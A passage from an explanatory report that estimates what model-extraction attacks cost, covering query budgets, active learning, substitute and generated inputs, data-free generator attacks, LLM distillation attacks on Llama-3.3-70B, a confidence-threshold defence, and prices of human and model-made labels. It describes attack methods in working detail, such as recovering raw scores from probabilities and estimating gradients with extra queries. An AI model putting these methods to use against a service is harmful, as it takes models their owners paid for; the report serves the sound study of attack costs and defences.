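|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62.35 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $387.82 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115.01 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5.42 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 76.1 |

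The fees are rough estimates. Google sold no service for three of the four tasks, so Krishna and colleagues extrapolated from its prices for other kinds of text analysis. The SST2 figure exactly matches a price of $1 per thousand calls with the first 5,000 free. Those free calls lower the average price per call most in small runs. On BoolQ, a run with 50 times the original number of queries reached 72.7% but raised the fee 95-fold, to $516.05, apparently because the free allowance had covered about half of the smaller run.

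On SST2, the copy is close to its final accuracy after 6,700 calls, and another 667,000, which cost about $667, add 1.8 points. On SQuAD, the copy keeps improving up to the largest budget, although each doubling of the budget adds less than the one before. On BoolQ, the copy trained on the smallest budget scores 62.1%, the same as always giving the more common answer, so it learned nothing measurable. That score is still 82% of the victim's 76.1%, so reporting only the ratio would overstate what the copy learned.

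On MNLI, the copies' accuracy levels off about six points below the victim's. A model trained on a tenth of the real dataset, 39,270 labelled sentence pairs, scores 81.9%, which no copy reached even with 3.9 million queries. The best copy scored 79.7% and took about 1.96 million calls, or roughly $1,960. Having the 39,270 pairs written and labelled for less than 5 cents each would have cost less and produced a better model.

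Much of the copies' accuracy came from BERT's pretraining, not from the API calls. When Krishna and colleagues trained a question-answering network without that pretraining on the same Wikipedia queries, it scored 58.9 on SQuAD instead of 86.1. The number of calls reported in such a paper is the number needed to adapt a particular starting model. An attacker with a worse one would need more calls, and might not reach the same accuracy at all. Better inputs also reduce the number of calls needed. Strings of random words worked surprisingly well on SST2, but with a tenth of the usual number of queries, random words gave 75.9% and Wikipedia sentences gave 89.6%. Data-free attacks on image classifiers, which have neither a pretrained starting model nor natural inputs, can need millions of calls.

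Probabilities mattered less than they did for logistic regression. With class names alone, the copies lost between 0.1 and 0.8 points at the same number of calls.

### Choosing which inputs to send

An attacker can also try to learn more from each call by sending the inputs whose answers will improve the copy most. Researchers developed this technique, called active learning, to reduce human labelling. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that model extraction is nearly the same problem.

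In the simplest example, inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and a hidden point separates the two classes. With randomly chosen inputs, finding that point to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. A learner who can choose inputs starts in the middle, sees which side the boundary is on, and halves the remaining range with each query, which takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. For an error of one in a thousand, that is 10 queries instead of roughly 1,000. For a linear boundary between two classes in $d$ dimensions, the number of labels grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$ with random inputs and $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with chosen ones, under certain assumptions about the data.

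They then prove that if a learning algorithm can invent its own inputs and needs $q$ labels to learn a type of model, an attacker can run it against the API and extract a model of that type with $q$ queries. Such algorithms work better with an API than with human annotators, because people have trouble labelling invented inputs that don't look like anything, while the victim model returns an answer regardless. In their experiments, about 900 Amazon queries, costing 9 cents, were enough to extract most linear classifiers from class names alone. When the service randomly falsified some of its answers, the cost rose to $3.65.

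These savings depend on the model having a simple, known form. A deep network's boundary is much more complex than a point on a line, and inputs invented near it may be useless noise. Pal, Gupta and colleagues therefore choose queries from real public data in *ActiveThief* (2020), using a method they had set out in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The attacker draws a random first set from a large pool of unlabelled images or text, queries the victim and trains a copy on the answers. The copy then classifies everything in the pool, and a selection rule uses the results to pick the next set, for instance the inputs the copy is least certain about. The attacker queries the victim with those, retrains the copy, and repeats until the budget runs out.

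On image tasks, copies trained with 30,000 queries selected from a pool of 100,000 agreed with the victim model 4.7 times as often as copies trained on random noise. On text tasks, they agreed 2.1 times as often. This comparison may overstate the benefit of selecting queries, because most of the gain could come from using real pictures and sentences. A fair test would compare the selected queries with 30,000 random draws from the same pool. Shafran and colleagues observe that the active-learning literature reports much smaller savings than some extraction papers do, and attribute the difference to the data that the attackers already had.

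Even where selection works, it reduces only the fees. The copy has to classify the whole pool before the rule can choose from it, so the attacker must own all 100,000 inputs to send 30,000. In the cost formula, $Q$ falls by 70% and $D$ stays the same. Suppose an input costs 1 cent and a call 0.1 cents. Collecting and sending the whole pool costs $1,100, and collecting it but sending only a selected 30,000 costs $1,030, a saving of 6%. Collecting just 30,000 inputs and sending all of them would cost $330, so the attacker pays an extra $700 for whatever improvement selection brings.

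With free public photographs, however, the saving is the full 70%. The saving is also large when calls are expensive. At 12.06 cents for an answer with long reasoning, sending 30,000 prompts instead of 100,000 saves about $8,400, far more than the pool costs. But a builder who pays people for labels can also use active learning, so if a cost estimate includes input selection for the attacker, it should include it for the builder too.

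It also isn't obvious which inputs to select. Krishna and colleagues had little success with active learning on text. They did find that some nonsense queries improve a copy far more than others, and that the best were those on which five separately trained victim models agreed. This is nearly the opposite of choosing the most uncertain inputs. A plausible explanation is that a photograph of an animal that the model is uncertain about lies near a real boundary between classes, whereas a string of random words has no right answer to learn. A real attacker doesn't have five victims to compare, but the researchers suggest that several copies might work instead.

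### When more calls do not help

People who estimate the cost of copying a language model often assume that a larger budget gives a better copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested this by running four of the six extraction attacks in their benchmark at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, and each copy started from a related model with 8 billion. Four-fifths of the prompts in the shared pool were ordinary requests from chatbot users, and the rest were questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense.

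SeqKD trains the copy directly on the victim's answers. SODA starts from the SeqKD copy and teaches it to prefer the victim's answers to its own. Model Leeching puts the queries into templates and keeps only the part of each response that contains the answer. QEDKS builds its own prompts from three starting questions, using templates and follow-ups. Accuracy is the average over six standard tests. Similarity measures how closely the copy's responses match the victim's in wording and meaning, where 1 means identical text.

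| Attack | Accuracy (%): 100 calls | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity: 100 calls | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 | 61.10 | 60.54 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86 | 61.12 | 61.44 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 | 61.05 | 56.30 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 | 59.10 | 57.69 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Only SODA's accuracy rose steadily, by 0.6 points for a hundredfold increase in calls. At the illustrative price for a written answer, that increase raises the fees from $1.26 to $126. Over the same range, SODA's similarity to the victim fell by half and its responses became more repetitive. The share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the same response rose from 12% to 41%. Model Leeching lost more than five points of accuracy.

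These results are weaker evidence against extraction than they first appear, because the copies may have had little to learn. SeqKD goes through its data once and updates the model at least once every 32 examples, so 100 queries produce about four updates. The score of 60.70% is therefore probably close to the 8-billion-parameter model's score before the attack, which Liu and colleagues don't report. The starting model had already been trained to follow general instructions, and a sample of everyday chatbot requests is unlikely to improve its science or mathematics. Prompts aimed at a skill it lacked might show a different trend.

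The training settings may also have caused the decline at 10,000 calls. Liu and colleagues didn't retune them for each budget, and settings that do no harm over four adjustments can damage a model over several hundred. An attacker who noticed the repetition would presumably change something and train again on the same answers, without paying more fees. The result therefore doesn't establish that large budgets produce worse copies. It does show that an attacker can't count on getting a better copy by paying for another 9,900 calls and changing nothing else.

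A cost estimate should therefore set $Q$ to the smallest budget at which someone has measured the required accuracy with a similar starting model and similar inputs. Extending a curve beyond its last point can overestimate or underestimate the copy's accuracy. A straight line through the first SQuAD results would put the copy above the victim well before 1×, while assuming no gains after 1× on BoolQ would miss almost six points that the attacker could still buy for about $500. If the curve levels off below the required accuracy, as it did on MNLI, the method has no break-even fee for that accuracy, because even with a free API the attacker would need better inputs, a better starting model or labels from another source.

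## Collecting or generating the inputs

Better inputs can cost more than the query fees they save. An attacker can collect in-distribution data, take substitute data from a public collection, or generate inputs with another model. A medical scan might cost several dollars to obtain, while a downloaded photograph is free and a generated picture takes a little computing time. But the cheaper inputs generally require more API calls, because the copy learns less about the real task from each answer.

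### In-distribution data

Shafran and colleagues measured how good a copy gets with in-distribution data alone. Their attacker has a random part of the victim model's training set, without the labels, and trains the copy on the probabilities that the API returns for those examples. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on the sentence-pair task MNLI.

| Share of the training data | CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy (%) | MNLI sentence pairs | Accuracy (%) |
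|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 10% | 5,000 | 79.21 | 39,270 | 77.85 |
| Copy, 50% | 25,000 | 92.09 | 196,351 | 81.94 |
| Victim, 100% | 50,000 | 95.54 | 392,702 | 83.64 |

The CIFAR-10 copy makes almost five times as many errors as the victim when trained on a tenth of the images, and a little under twice as many when trained on half. The MNLI copy loses much less accuracy, presumably because it starts from BERT. Training settings also matter. Krishna and colleagues' model, trained with true labels for a tenth of the MNLI data, scored four points higher than this copy.

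Easier tasks need less data. For recognizing house numbers in street photographs (the SVHN dataset) and judging whether a sentence is positive, 5% of the training set was enough. Shafran and colleagues found that three CIFAR-10 victim models of different sizes but similar accuracy were about equally easy to copy.

The obstacle is getting the data, because a real attacker can't draw at random from the owner's training set and would have to find similar examples elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues consider this practically free for CIFAR-10, since pictures of cats, trucks and the like are plentiful online. But if the inputs are scans at $2 each, 25,000 of them cost $50,000 before the attacker makes any API calls.

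### Substitute data

*Knockoff Nets* tests whether an attacker can avoid that expense by sending pictures collected for another purpose. Orekondy and colleagues trained four victim models. The first three recognise 256 kinds of object (Caltech256), 200 bird species (CUBS200) and 67 types of indoor scene (Indoor67), respectively, and the fourth grades diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale (Diabetic5). The queries were random photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, or from a 550,000-image subset of OpenImages, which was gathered from Flickr. The last three columns give the copies' accuracy in percent.

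| Victim | Training images | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy (%) | Victim's own images | 60,000 from ImageNet | 60,000 from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 23,300 | 42% | 78.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| CUBS200 | 6,000 | 1% | 76.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 65.6 |
| Indoor67 | 14,300 | 15% | 74.9 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| Diabetic5 | 34,100 | 0% | 58.1 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 47.0 |

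ImageNet contains only about 1% of the 200 bird species, yet the copy trained on its photographs is 2.3 points less accurate than one trained on the owner's bird pictures. The ImageNet copy took 60,000 calls instead of 6,000. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image APIs at $1 to $2 per thousand calls, so the extra 54,000 calls cost $54 to $108, or 0.9 to 1.8 cents for each bird photograph they replaced. Most attackers who could tolerate the lower accuracy would accept that cost.

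Orekondy and colleagues looked at the photographs that the victim model had assigned to classes missing from the substitute collection, and found that the labels made no sense for the images. Surprisingly, the copy could still learn from these pairs, presumably because the probabilities reflect which colours, shapes and textures the victim associates with each class.

The copy of the eye-disease model, trained without any eye scans, reaches 0.82 times the victim's accuracy. This ratio overstates the copy's success because guessing alone would score 20% on the test set, which contains equal numbers of the five grades. The copy achieves 73% of the victim's margin over guessing, compared with 90% when it is trained on real scans.

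In all four cases, both the victims and the copies started from networks already trained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which retested the attack, also describes an attacker who builds on public pre-trained networks. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, the attack worked well in the retest even when the copy had a different architecture, provided that both models started from pre-trained networks. The attacker therefore doesn't pay for task data but still relies on a large labelled dataset that other people paid for.

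**The $30 copy.** Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial API that describes facial features. The API returns nothing useful for a picture without a face, so they used 220,000 celebrity portraits from a public collection and 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages. With up to 30,000 calls, the copies reached between 0.76 and 0.82 times the API's performance. Those trained on the more varied OpenImages faces reached 0.82 on test images from both collections.

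The $30 fee covers 30,000 calls at $1 per thousand; at $2 per thousand, it would be $60. It excludes training and the photographs, which were free. It also seems to exclude the test labels for about 5,000 images, which came from the API with some manual screening. So $30 is a fair figure for $fQ$, but the resulting copy was noticeably worse than the original.

**How similar the substitutes must be.** Truong and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 victim model that was 95.5% accurate, using three other image collections. CIFAR-100 produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy, but its images are similar to CIFAR-10's because both collections come from the same larger set of tiny photographs. Copies made with house numbers reached at most 66.6%, and those made with handwritten digits 37.2%. When they blended CIFAR-10 images with digits or house numbers, accuracy fell as the share of the foreign image grew.

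The difficulty of the task also matters. Truong and colleagues copied a house-number classifier to more than 84% accuracy using only random noise as input. An attacker therefore can't tell from a substitute collection's content alone whether it will work, and may have to pay for API calls and test-set labels to find out.

### Data-free extraction

For tasks with no good substitute data, Truong and colleagues train the copy together with a generator, in four steps:

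1. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. At the start this is just noise.
2. The attacker sends the image to the API, runs the copy on it, and measures how far the two disagree:

$$L(x) = \sum_k |v_k - s_k|,$$

where $v_k$ and $s_k$ are the scores that the victim and the copy give class $k$ before converting them to probabilities.

3. The attacker adjusts the copy to make $L$ smaller.
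4. The attacker adjusts the generator to make $L$ larger, so that it produces images the copy still gets wrong.

The API returns probabilities instead of raw scores, but the attacker can recover the scores almost exactly by taking the probabilities' logarithms and subtracting the average log. This works because a classifier's raw scores average close to zero. Without the subtraction, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88.1% to 73.2%.

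Step 4 is harder. Adjusting the generator requires knowing how $L$ would change if each pixel changed, and the attacker can't compute that for a hidden model. Instead, the attacker shifts the image by a tiny step $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, queries the victim again, and estimates

$$g = d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 that is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a single random direction gives a very rough estimate. Averaging several would improve it, but each takes another call. Truong and colleagues found the rough version good enough: it reached 85% accuracy after 10 million calls, while averaging ten directions took 20 million.

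Each round takes 1,792 calls, 512 to adjust the generator and 1,280 to train the copy. A budget of 20 million calls allows about 11,000 rounds, giving the copy 14 million labelled images to train on, nearly 300 times as many as the owner had.

The method needs so many calls partly because the generator has to learn from the victim's outputs which images are informative. This also changes during training, since an image that exposes an error in the copy is less useful once the copy has corrected it. A house-number classifier was much easier to copy. With 2 million calls, the copy reached 95.2% accuracy, against the victim's 96.2%.

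Later methods need fewer queries, but those that start with an untrained generator still tend to need millions. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reaches 75% on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries and improves slowly after that. *CaBaGe* (2024), which uses several generators and sends only some of their images, gets within two points of its victim on CIFAR-100 (75.96% against 77.52%). *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a method that reuses generated images to reduce costs, and notes that data-free extraction is no longer limited to images.

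The attack costs much less when the API explains its predictions. Some services report how strongly each pixel influenced a prediction, which removes the guesswork in step 4. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use such explanations, lists one that reached 81.13% on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million calls, where a rerun of Truong and colleagues' method took 20 million. With 20 million calls, the explanation-based attack reached 91.61%.

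### Why unrelated queries help

An attacker with a few real examples could add cheap inputs to them. Shafran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a total of 50,000 queries, the size of the training set. They queried the real images first and used random noise, pictures of house numbers or CIFAR-100 images for the rest. The extra queries raised accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the real data, but by at most 1.4% when it had half (both figures are apparently in percentage points).

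| Real images | Other queries | Accuracy with hard labels (%) | Accuracy with soft labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49,500 random noise | 26.43 | 47.24 |
| 500 | 49,500 house numbers | 68.14 | 75.33 |
| 5,000 | 45,000 random noise | 81.31 | 82.56 |

The 5,000 real images alone gave 79.21%, so the 45,000 calls with noise raised the result by about three points. Soft labels helped an attacker with poor inputs a lot and one with good inputs very little. Shafran and colleagues also varied the number of extra queries and found that adding more had a limited effect in most cases.

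The inputs for MNLI were Wikipedia sentences, strings of real words and strings of random letters, and the random letters helped least. Text made of real words shares much of its vocabulary with MNLI, so it is closer to the model's normal input than random pixels are to photographs.

Shafran and colleagues use a simple example to explain why pictures of house numbers can help an attacker copy a classifier of cats and dogs. Their example classifier takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and separates two classes by the line $y = \alpha x$. Real inputs have $x$ between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, the attacker only has to find $\alpha$, and two data points anywhere are enough.

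Now suppose that the boundary bends at 20 and at 80 and follows a different line on each side. Nothing has changed for real inputs, so an attacker who knows the domain can ignore the bends and still needs just two points. An attacker who doesn't know where the real range begins and ends has to learn all three lines, which have five unknowns and take at least six points. With two additional lines on each side, there are nine unknowns and the attacker needs at least ten points. Queries outside the domain are useful only to the extent that the model follows the same rule there.

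Shafran and colleagues then made real classifiers behave like the bent line. Their modified victim returns the original model's answer to a query only if that model's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it returns made-up probabilities that favour a wrong class. Similar inputs get similar false answers, which form boundaries that an attacker can waste effort copying. With a high threshold, the accuracy of attackers who relied on extra queries fell towards that of attackers who had sent only their real data, and sometimes below it. The effect was weaker on MNLI for Wikipedia sentences and strings of real words, because the model was often confident about those too.

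This experiment shows that unrelated queries work because ordinary models give informative outputs for inputs outside their domain, but it doesn't show that attackers will encounter models that don't. The modification also makes the model less accurate for honest customers. At a threshold of 90%, accuracy on genuine CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.5% to 84.1%, and at 95% it fell to 60.4%. Shafran and colleagues present the modification as a measurement tool, not as a defence.

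After softening the victim's probabilities with a temperature of 2, they also estimate that a random image has only a 0.00001% chance of falling in the region where the CIFAR-10 victim is confident, which would make blind search hopeless. Without the softening, the victim was confident about 59% of random images, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how one defines the region.

Their conclusion that an attacker can't save on both data and queries assumes that a model's answers outside its domain reveal little about its behaviour inside it. That assumption didn't hold for the bird classifier or for Zhu and colleagues, who used 100,000 ImageNet photographs to come within a percentage point of a CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy.

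### Generators that can already draw

Training a generator from scratch to make informative images uses much of the query budget. Newer attacks avoid this by using a publicly available diffusion model that has already been trained on a large collection of images. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, usually guided by a text description.

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to copy CIFAR-10 classifiers. They generated 200,000 images with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by a class name, then shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. They first trained the copy on these images, using the class name in each prompt as the label. Then they sent 5,000 of the images to the victim, once each, and trained the copy further on the hard labels it returned.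 The copy reached 81.58% accuracy, against about 94% for the victim. Five older data-free methods, also limited to 5,000 queries, scored between 10% and 13%, about as good as guessing.

The copy had already reached 80.6% before the attacker sent any queries. The victim model's 5,000 answers added about one percentage point. The rest came from training on data and labels that the diffusion model supplied. When Shi and colleagues skipped this first stage, the copy reached 47.9%. The attacker also has to know the class names, which *Knockoff Nets* does not require.

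Querying the victim helps more in other settings. With soft labels, the same 5,000 calls gave 88.8%, eight points above the model that made no queries. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 45.5% without queries to 60.51% with 150,000 hard labels, still far below the victim's 79.89%. The soft-label result is better evidence that copying can take both less data and fewer queries, though it needs replication. The paper's figures are not entirely consistent, since it gives 87% in one place for 5,000 CIFAR-10 queries. On one ten-class part of ImageNet, it also reports a surprisingly large gain of ten points from getting soft instead of hard labels for only 30 images.

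*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, which internally represents each picture as a compact list of numbers. The attack searches over those numbers for pictures on which the victim model's predictions are least certain, using earlier answers to predict where to look next. It generates slight variations of each picture it finds, queries the victim with all of them, and trains the copy on the answers.

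The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with hard labels. They measure fidelity (agreement with the victim), not accuracy.

| Attack, as run by Thesia and Suthar | 2,000 calls | 10,000 calls | 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| Substitute photographs (Knockoff Nets) | 35.4% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Untrained generator (Truong and colleagues' method) | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |

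DiMEx does better with few calls, but its advantage is gone by 100,000. The bottom row is hard to believe. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million calls, with full probabilities, to reach 85% accuracy, but here their method reaches 85% agreement with a hundredth of the calls and less information per call. Shi and colleagues got almost nothing from the same method with 5,000 calls. It's also unclear how DiMEx searches for uncertainty when the API returns only a class name. These results are weak evidence about how many calls an attacker would need.

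Neither paper refutes Shafran and colleagues' point that an attacker needs some source of knowledge about the real inputs. A diffusion model that can draw a frog or a truck on request already contains much knowledge of the CIFAR-10 distribution. Oliynyk and colleagues similarly consider pre-trained networks an overlooked part of what an attacker knows, since the copy starts with an advantage if the pre-training data resemble the victim's data.

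The attacker's bill, however, is the same no matter who paid for that knowledge. If a rented graphics card costs $1 an hour and makes one image per second, 200,000 images cost about $56, far less than collecting and labelling 50,000 photographs at a few cents each. When a public generator can draw the images a task needs, an attacker can probably save on both data and queries. But anyone building a model without the API can spend the same $56, and in Shi and colleagues' experiment would reach 80.6% accuracy. Because the generator lowers the cost of this best alternative as well as the cost of copying, any claim about this kind of attack should include the accuracy with zero queries.

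The advantage should shrink for inputs that public image generators produce poorly, such as unusual medical scans or faults on a particular production line. Thesia and Suthar cite medical and industrial images as the reason for a data-free method, but test theirs on images of house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects.

### Trading inputs for queries

The table shows results for CIFAR-10. For images from an untrained generator, $D$ is about equal to $Q$ because nearly every call sends a new or slightly altered image.

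| Inputs | $D$ | $Q$ | Copy (%) | Victim (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 79.2 | 95.5 | Shafran and colleagues |
| Real training images | 25,000 | 25,000 | 92.1 | 95.5 | Shafran and colleagues |
| 500 real images, 49,500 house numbers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 75.3 | 95.5 | Shafran and colleagues |
| Selected ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 94.4 | 95.0 | Zhu and colleagues |
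| Untrained generator | 10 million | 10 million | 85.0 | 95.5 | Truong and colleagues |
| Untrained generator | 20 million | 20 million | 88.1 | 95.5 | Truong and colleagues |
| Untrained generator | 30 million | 30 million | 89.9 | 95.5 | Truong and colleagues |
| Diffusion model, no queries | 200,000 | 0 | 80.6 | 93.9 | Shi and colleagues |
| Diffusion model, hard labels | 200,000 | 5,000 | 81.6 | 93.9 | Shi and colleagues |
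| Diffusion model, soft labels | 200,000 | 5,000 | 88.8 | 93.9 | Shi and colleagues |
| Diffusion model, hard labels | 200,000 | 200,000 | 87.9 | 93.9 | Shi and colleagues |

Shafran and colleagues used the same victim and training settings as Truong and colleagues, so comparing their results gives a reasonable estimate of how many API calls each real image replaces. Linear interpolation between the two results for real images puts the number needed for 85% accuracy at about 14,000. An untrained generator needs 10 million calls to reach the same accuracy, or roughly 700 per real image. At 88.1% accuracy, it needs more than 1,000 per real image. Accuracy usually rises quickly and then levels off, so the attacker probably needs fewer real images than this estimate, and each one replaces even more calls.

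If $r$ is the number of calls that replace one real image, generating inputs from scratch is cheaper when

$$a > (r - 1)f,$$

because the real image also takes one call. At 50 cents per thousand calls and $r = 700$, the threshold is about 35 cents. An attacker who can find real photographs for less than that should collect them.

Substitute photographs replace real images at a far better rate. For each of the four victim models in *Knockoff Nets*, 60,000 ImageNet pictures produced a somewhat weaker copy than the owner's own 6,000 to 34,100 images did. One real image was therefore worth at least 1.8 substitutes for the eye-scan model and at least ten for the bird model. Even at $2 per thousand calls, querying the API with ten substitutes costs only 2 cents. These ratios are minimums because the copies were weaker, and adding more substitutes might never close the gap in accuracy.

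With a diffusion model and soft labels, the attacker needs fewer calls than with real images. Shi and colleagues reached 88.8% with 5,000 calls and 200,000 generated pictures. By the same straight-line estimate, matching that would take about 20,000 real images, each with its own call. At $56 for the generated pictures, each real image replaced costs about 0.3 cents.

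## What a label costs without the victim model

The price of a label from a source other than the victim model, $l$, has recently ranged from a few thousandths of a cent to almost a dollar, not counting labels from specialists. Cheap labels may contain more errors, in which case the builder needs more examples or ends up with a worse model.

### Human labels

Amazon set the 4-cent price of the labels in the CIFAR-10 example. Its cloud business, AWS, let customers send labelling work to Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. According to AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, a customer could pay each worker between 1.2 cents and $1.20 to classify an image or a piece of text. Prices started at 3.6 cents for drawing a box around an object and 84 cents for segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to an object. AWS advised customers to offer more for tasks that took longer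 in a trial.

These amounts went to a single worker. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* lists a further charge for each object and recommends using several workers per object. The customer pays each worker separately. For 50,000 photographs at the lowest rate, one worker per photograph costs $600 and three cost $1,800. Having three workers segment each photograph would cost at least $126,000.

New customers can no longer buy labels this way, because AWS closed its labelling service to them on July 30, 2026, according to its *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. A month later, The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that Mechanical Turk would shut permanently on September 30. The best guide to current prices is probably what researchers have recently paid elsewhere.

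Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hired six German speakers through the platform Prolific to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They paid £9 an hour, plus a platform fee of a third. The study cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each, but this average includes comments labelled by one, three or six people. In the main round, the workers made 6,650 judgements in 18 hours, about one every ten seconds. One judgement therefore cost about 4.3 cents, and three cost 13 cents.

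Labels cost more when the task is harder. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the annotator identifies each thing a text expresses an opinion about and decides whether that opinion is positive or negative. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41 for each example labelled by three crowd workers, or about 55 cents at the exchange rate Hakimi and colleagues used.

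Some of the work also turns out to be useless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. They cost 41 cents per example, but 93 cents per usable example once the researchers had dropped the unreliable workers, whom they still had to pay. Local students cost 69 cents. The 93 cents is the better estimate for a buyer who doesn't know the right answers. The crowd cost less than the students per correct answer, at 60 cents against 85, but that figure must include correct answers from the dropped workers, which such a buyer couldn't pick out.

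All of this fits in one formula. If $m$ people label each item, each takes $t$ hours at an hourly wage $w$, the platform adds a share $\phi$, and the buyer can use a share $s$ of the work, then

$$l = \frac{m\,w\,t\,(1+\phi)}{s}.$$

Specialists have a higher wage $w$ and take more time per label $t$. Suppose an eye doctor charges $150 an hour and grades a scan in two minutes, with no platform fee. One reading costs $5 and three cost $15. Grading the 34,100 scans behind the eye-disease model in *Knockoff Nets* would cost about $170,000 with one reading per scan, or about $510,000 with three. The wage and the time are invented, so assessing a real model requires a real quote. But even at a fifth of that price, a reading costs $1, which is 23 times the price of a judgement about a TikTok comment.

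### Labels from other models

Researchers have used one model to label data for another since at least 2021. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) recounts that Wang and colleagues reported savings of 50 to 96% that year by having GPT-3 label everything and people relabel the items on which its confidence was lowest. According to Hakimi and colleagues, Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT was more accurate than crowd workers on several text tasks, measured against trained annotators' labels, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

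Current prices are much lower. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine models on 34 text classification tasks from political science, such as finding the topic of a text or the position it takes. Each model labelled the same 16,425 items. This cost about $4 ($0.00024 per label) with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and about $71 ($0.0043 per label) with the larger gpt-5.5. At these rates, 50,000 labels would cost $12 with gpt-5.4-nano or $216 with gpt-5.5, compared with about $2,200 for single judgements on Prolific.

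Hilbig measured quality by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that are assigned) and has a maximum of 1. The small model averaged 0.632. The large one cost 18 times as much and averaged 0.660, a gain of 0.028. Neither score is high, although some of the shortfall may come from debatable human labels. The models did best on simple tasks. On the most complex tasks, which had at least eight classes in regular use or asked for several labels per item, even the best commercial model for each task averaged only 0.605.

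A builder can also avoid API fees by running a model locally. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, averaged 0.648 in the same test while running on a laptop. It labeled 500 items in about 29 minutes, so 50,000 would take about two days. If the builder compares the best commercial model with the best downloadable model for each task, the commercial models lead by only 0.015 on average.

Not every model label is cheap. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, a 14,000-fold range. The sentiment paper estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro costs 36 cents per example, assuming about 10,000 tokens each, which is nearly the price of three crowd workers. It estimates at most a quarter of a cent per example for a model the researchers host themselves.

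| Who labels | Task | Price per labelled item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | Political texts | $0.00024 | Hilbig |
| GPT-5.2, batch discount | Hostile comments | $0.0011 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Self-hosted model | Aspect-based sentiment | up to $0.0025 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| gpt-5.5 | Political texts | $0.0043 | Hilbig |
| One Prolific worker | Hostile comments | $0.043 | Hakimi and colleagues |
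| GPT-5.2 Pro | Aspect-based sentiment | $0.36 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Three crowd workers | Aspect-based sentiment | about $0.55 | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* |
| Crowd workers, usable answers only | Meaning of "they" | $0.93 | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |

Someone building a classifier cares about how good a model the labels produce. Hakimi and colleagues tested this by training some small classifiers on 3,800 comments that people had labelled and others on 24,774 comments, over six times as many, that GPT-5.2 had labelled for $28. When tested against human labels, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better, at what the paper calls roughly a tenth of the cost. That ratio slightly overstates the saving, because it prices the 3,800 human labels at the study's average of 8.3 cents each. At 4.3 cents each they would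 cost about $165, so GPT-5.2's labels cost about a sixth as much.

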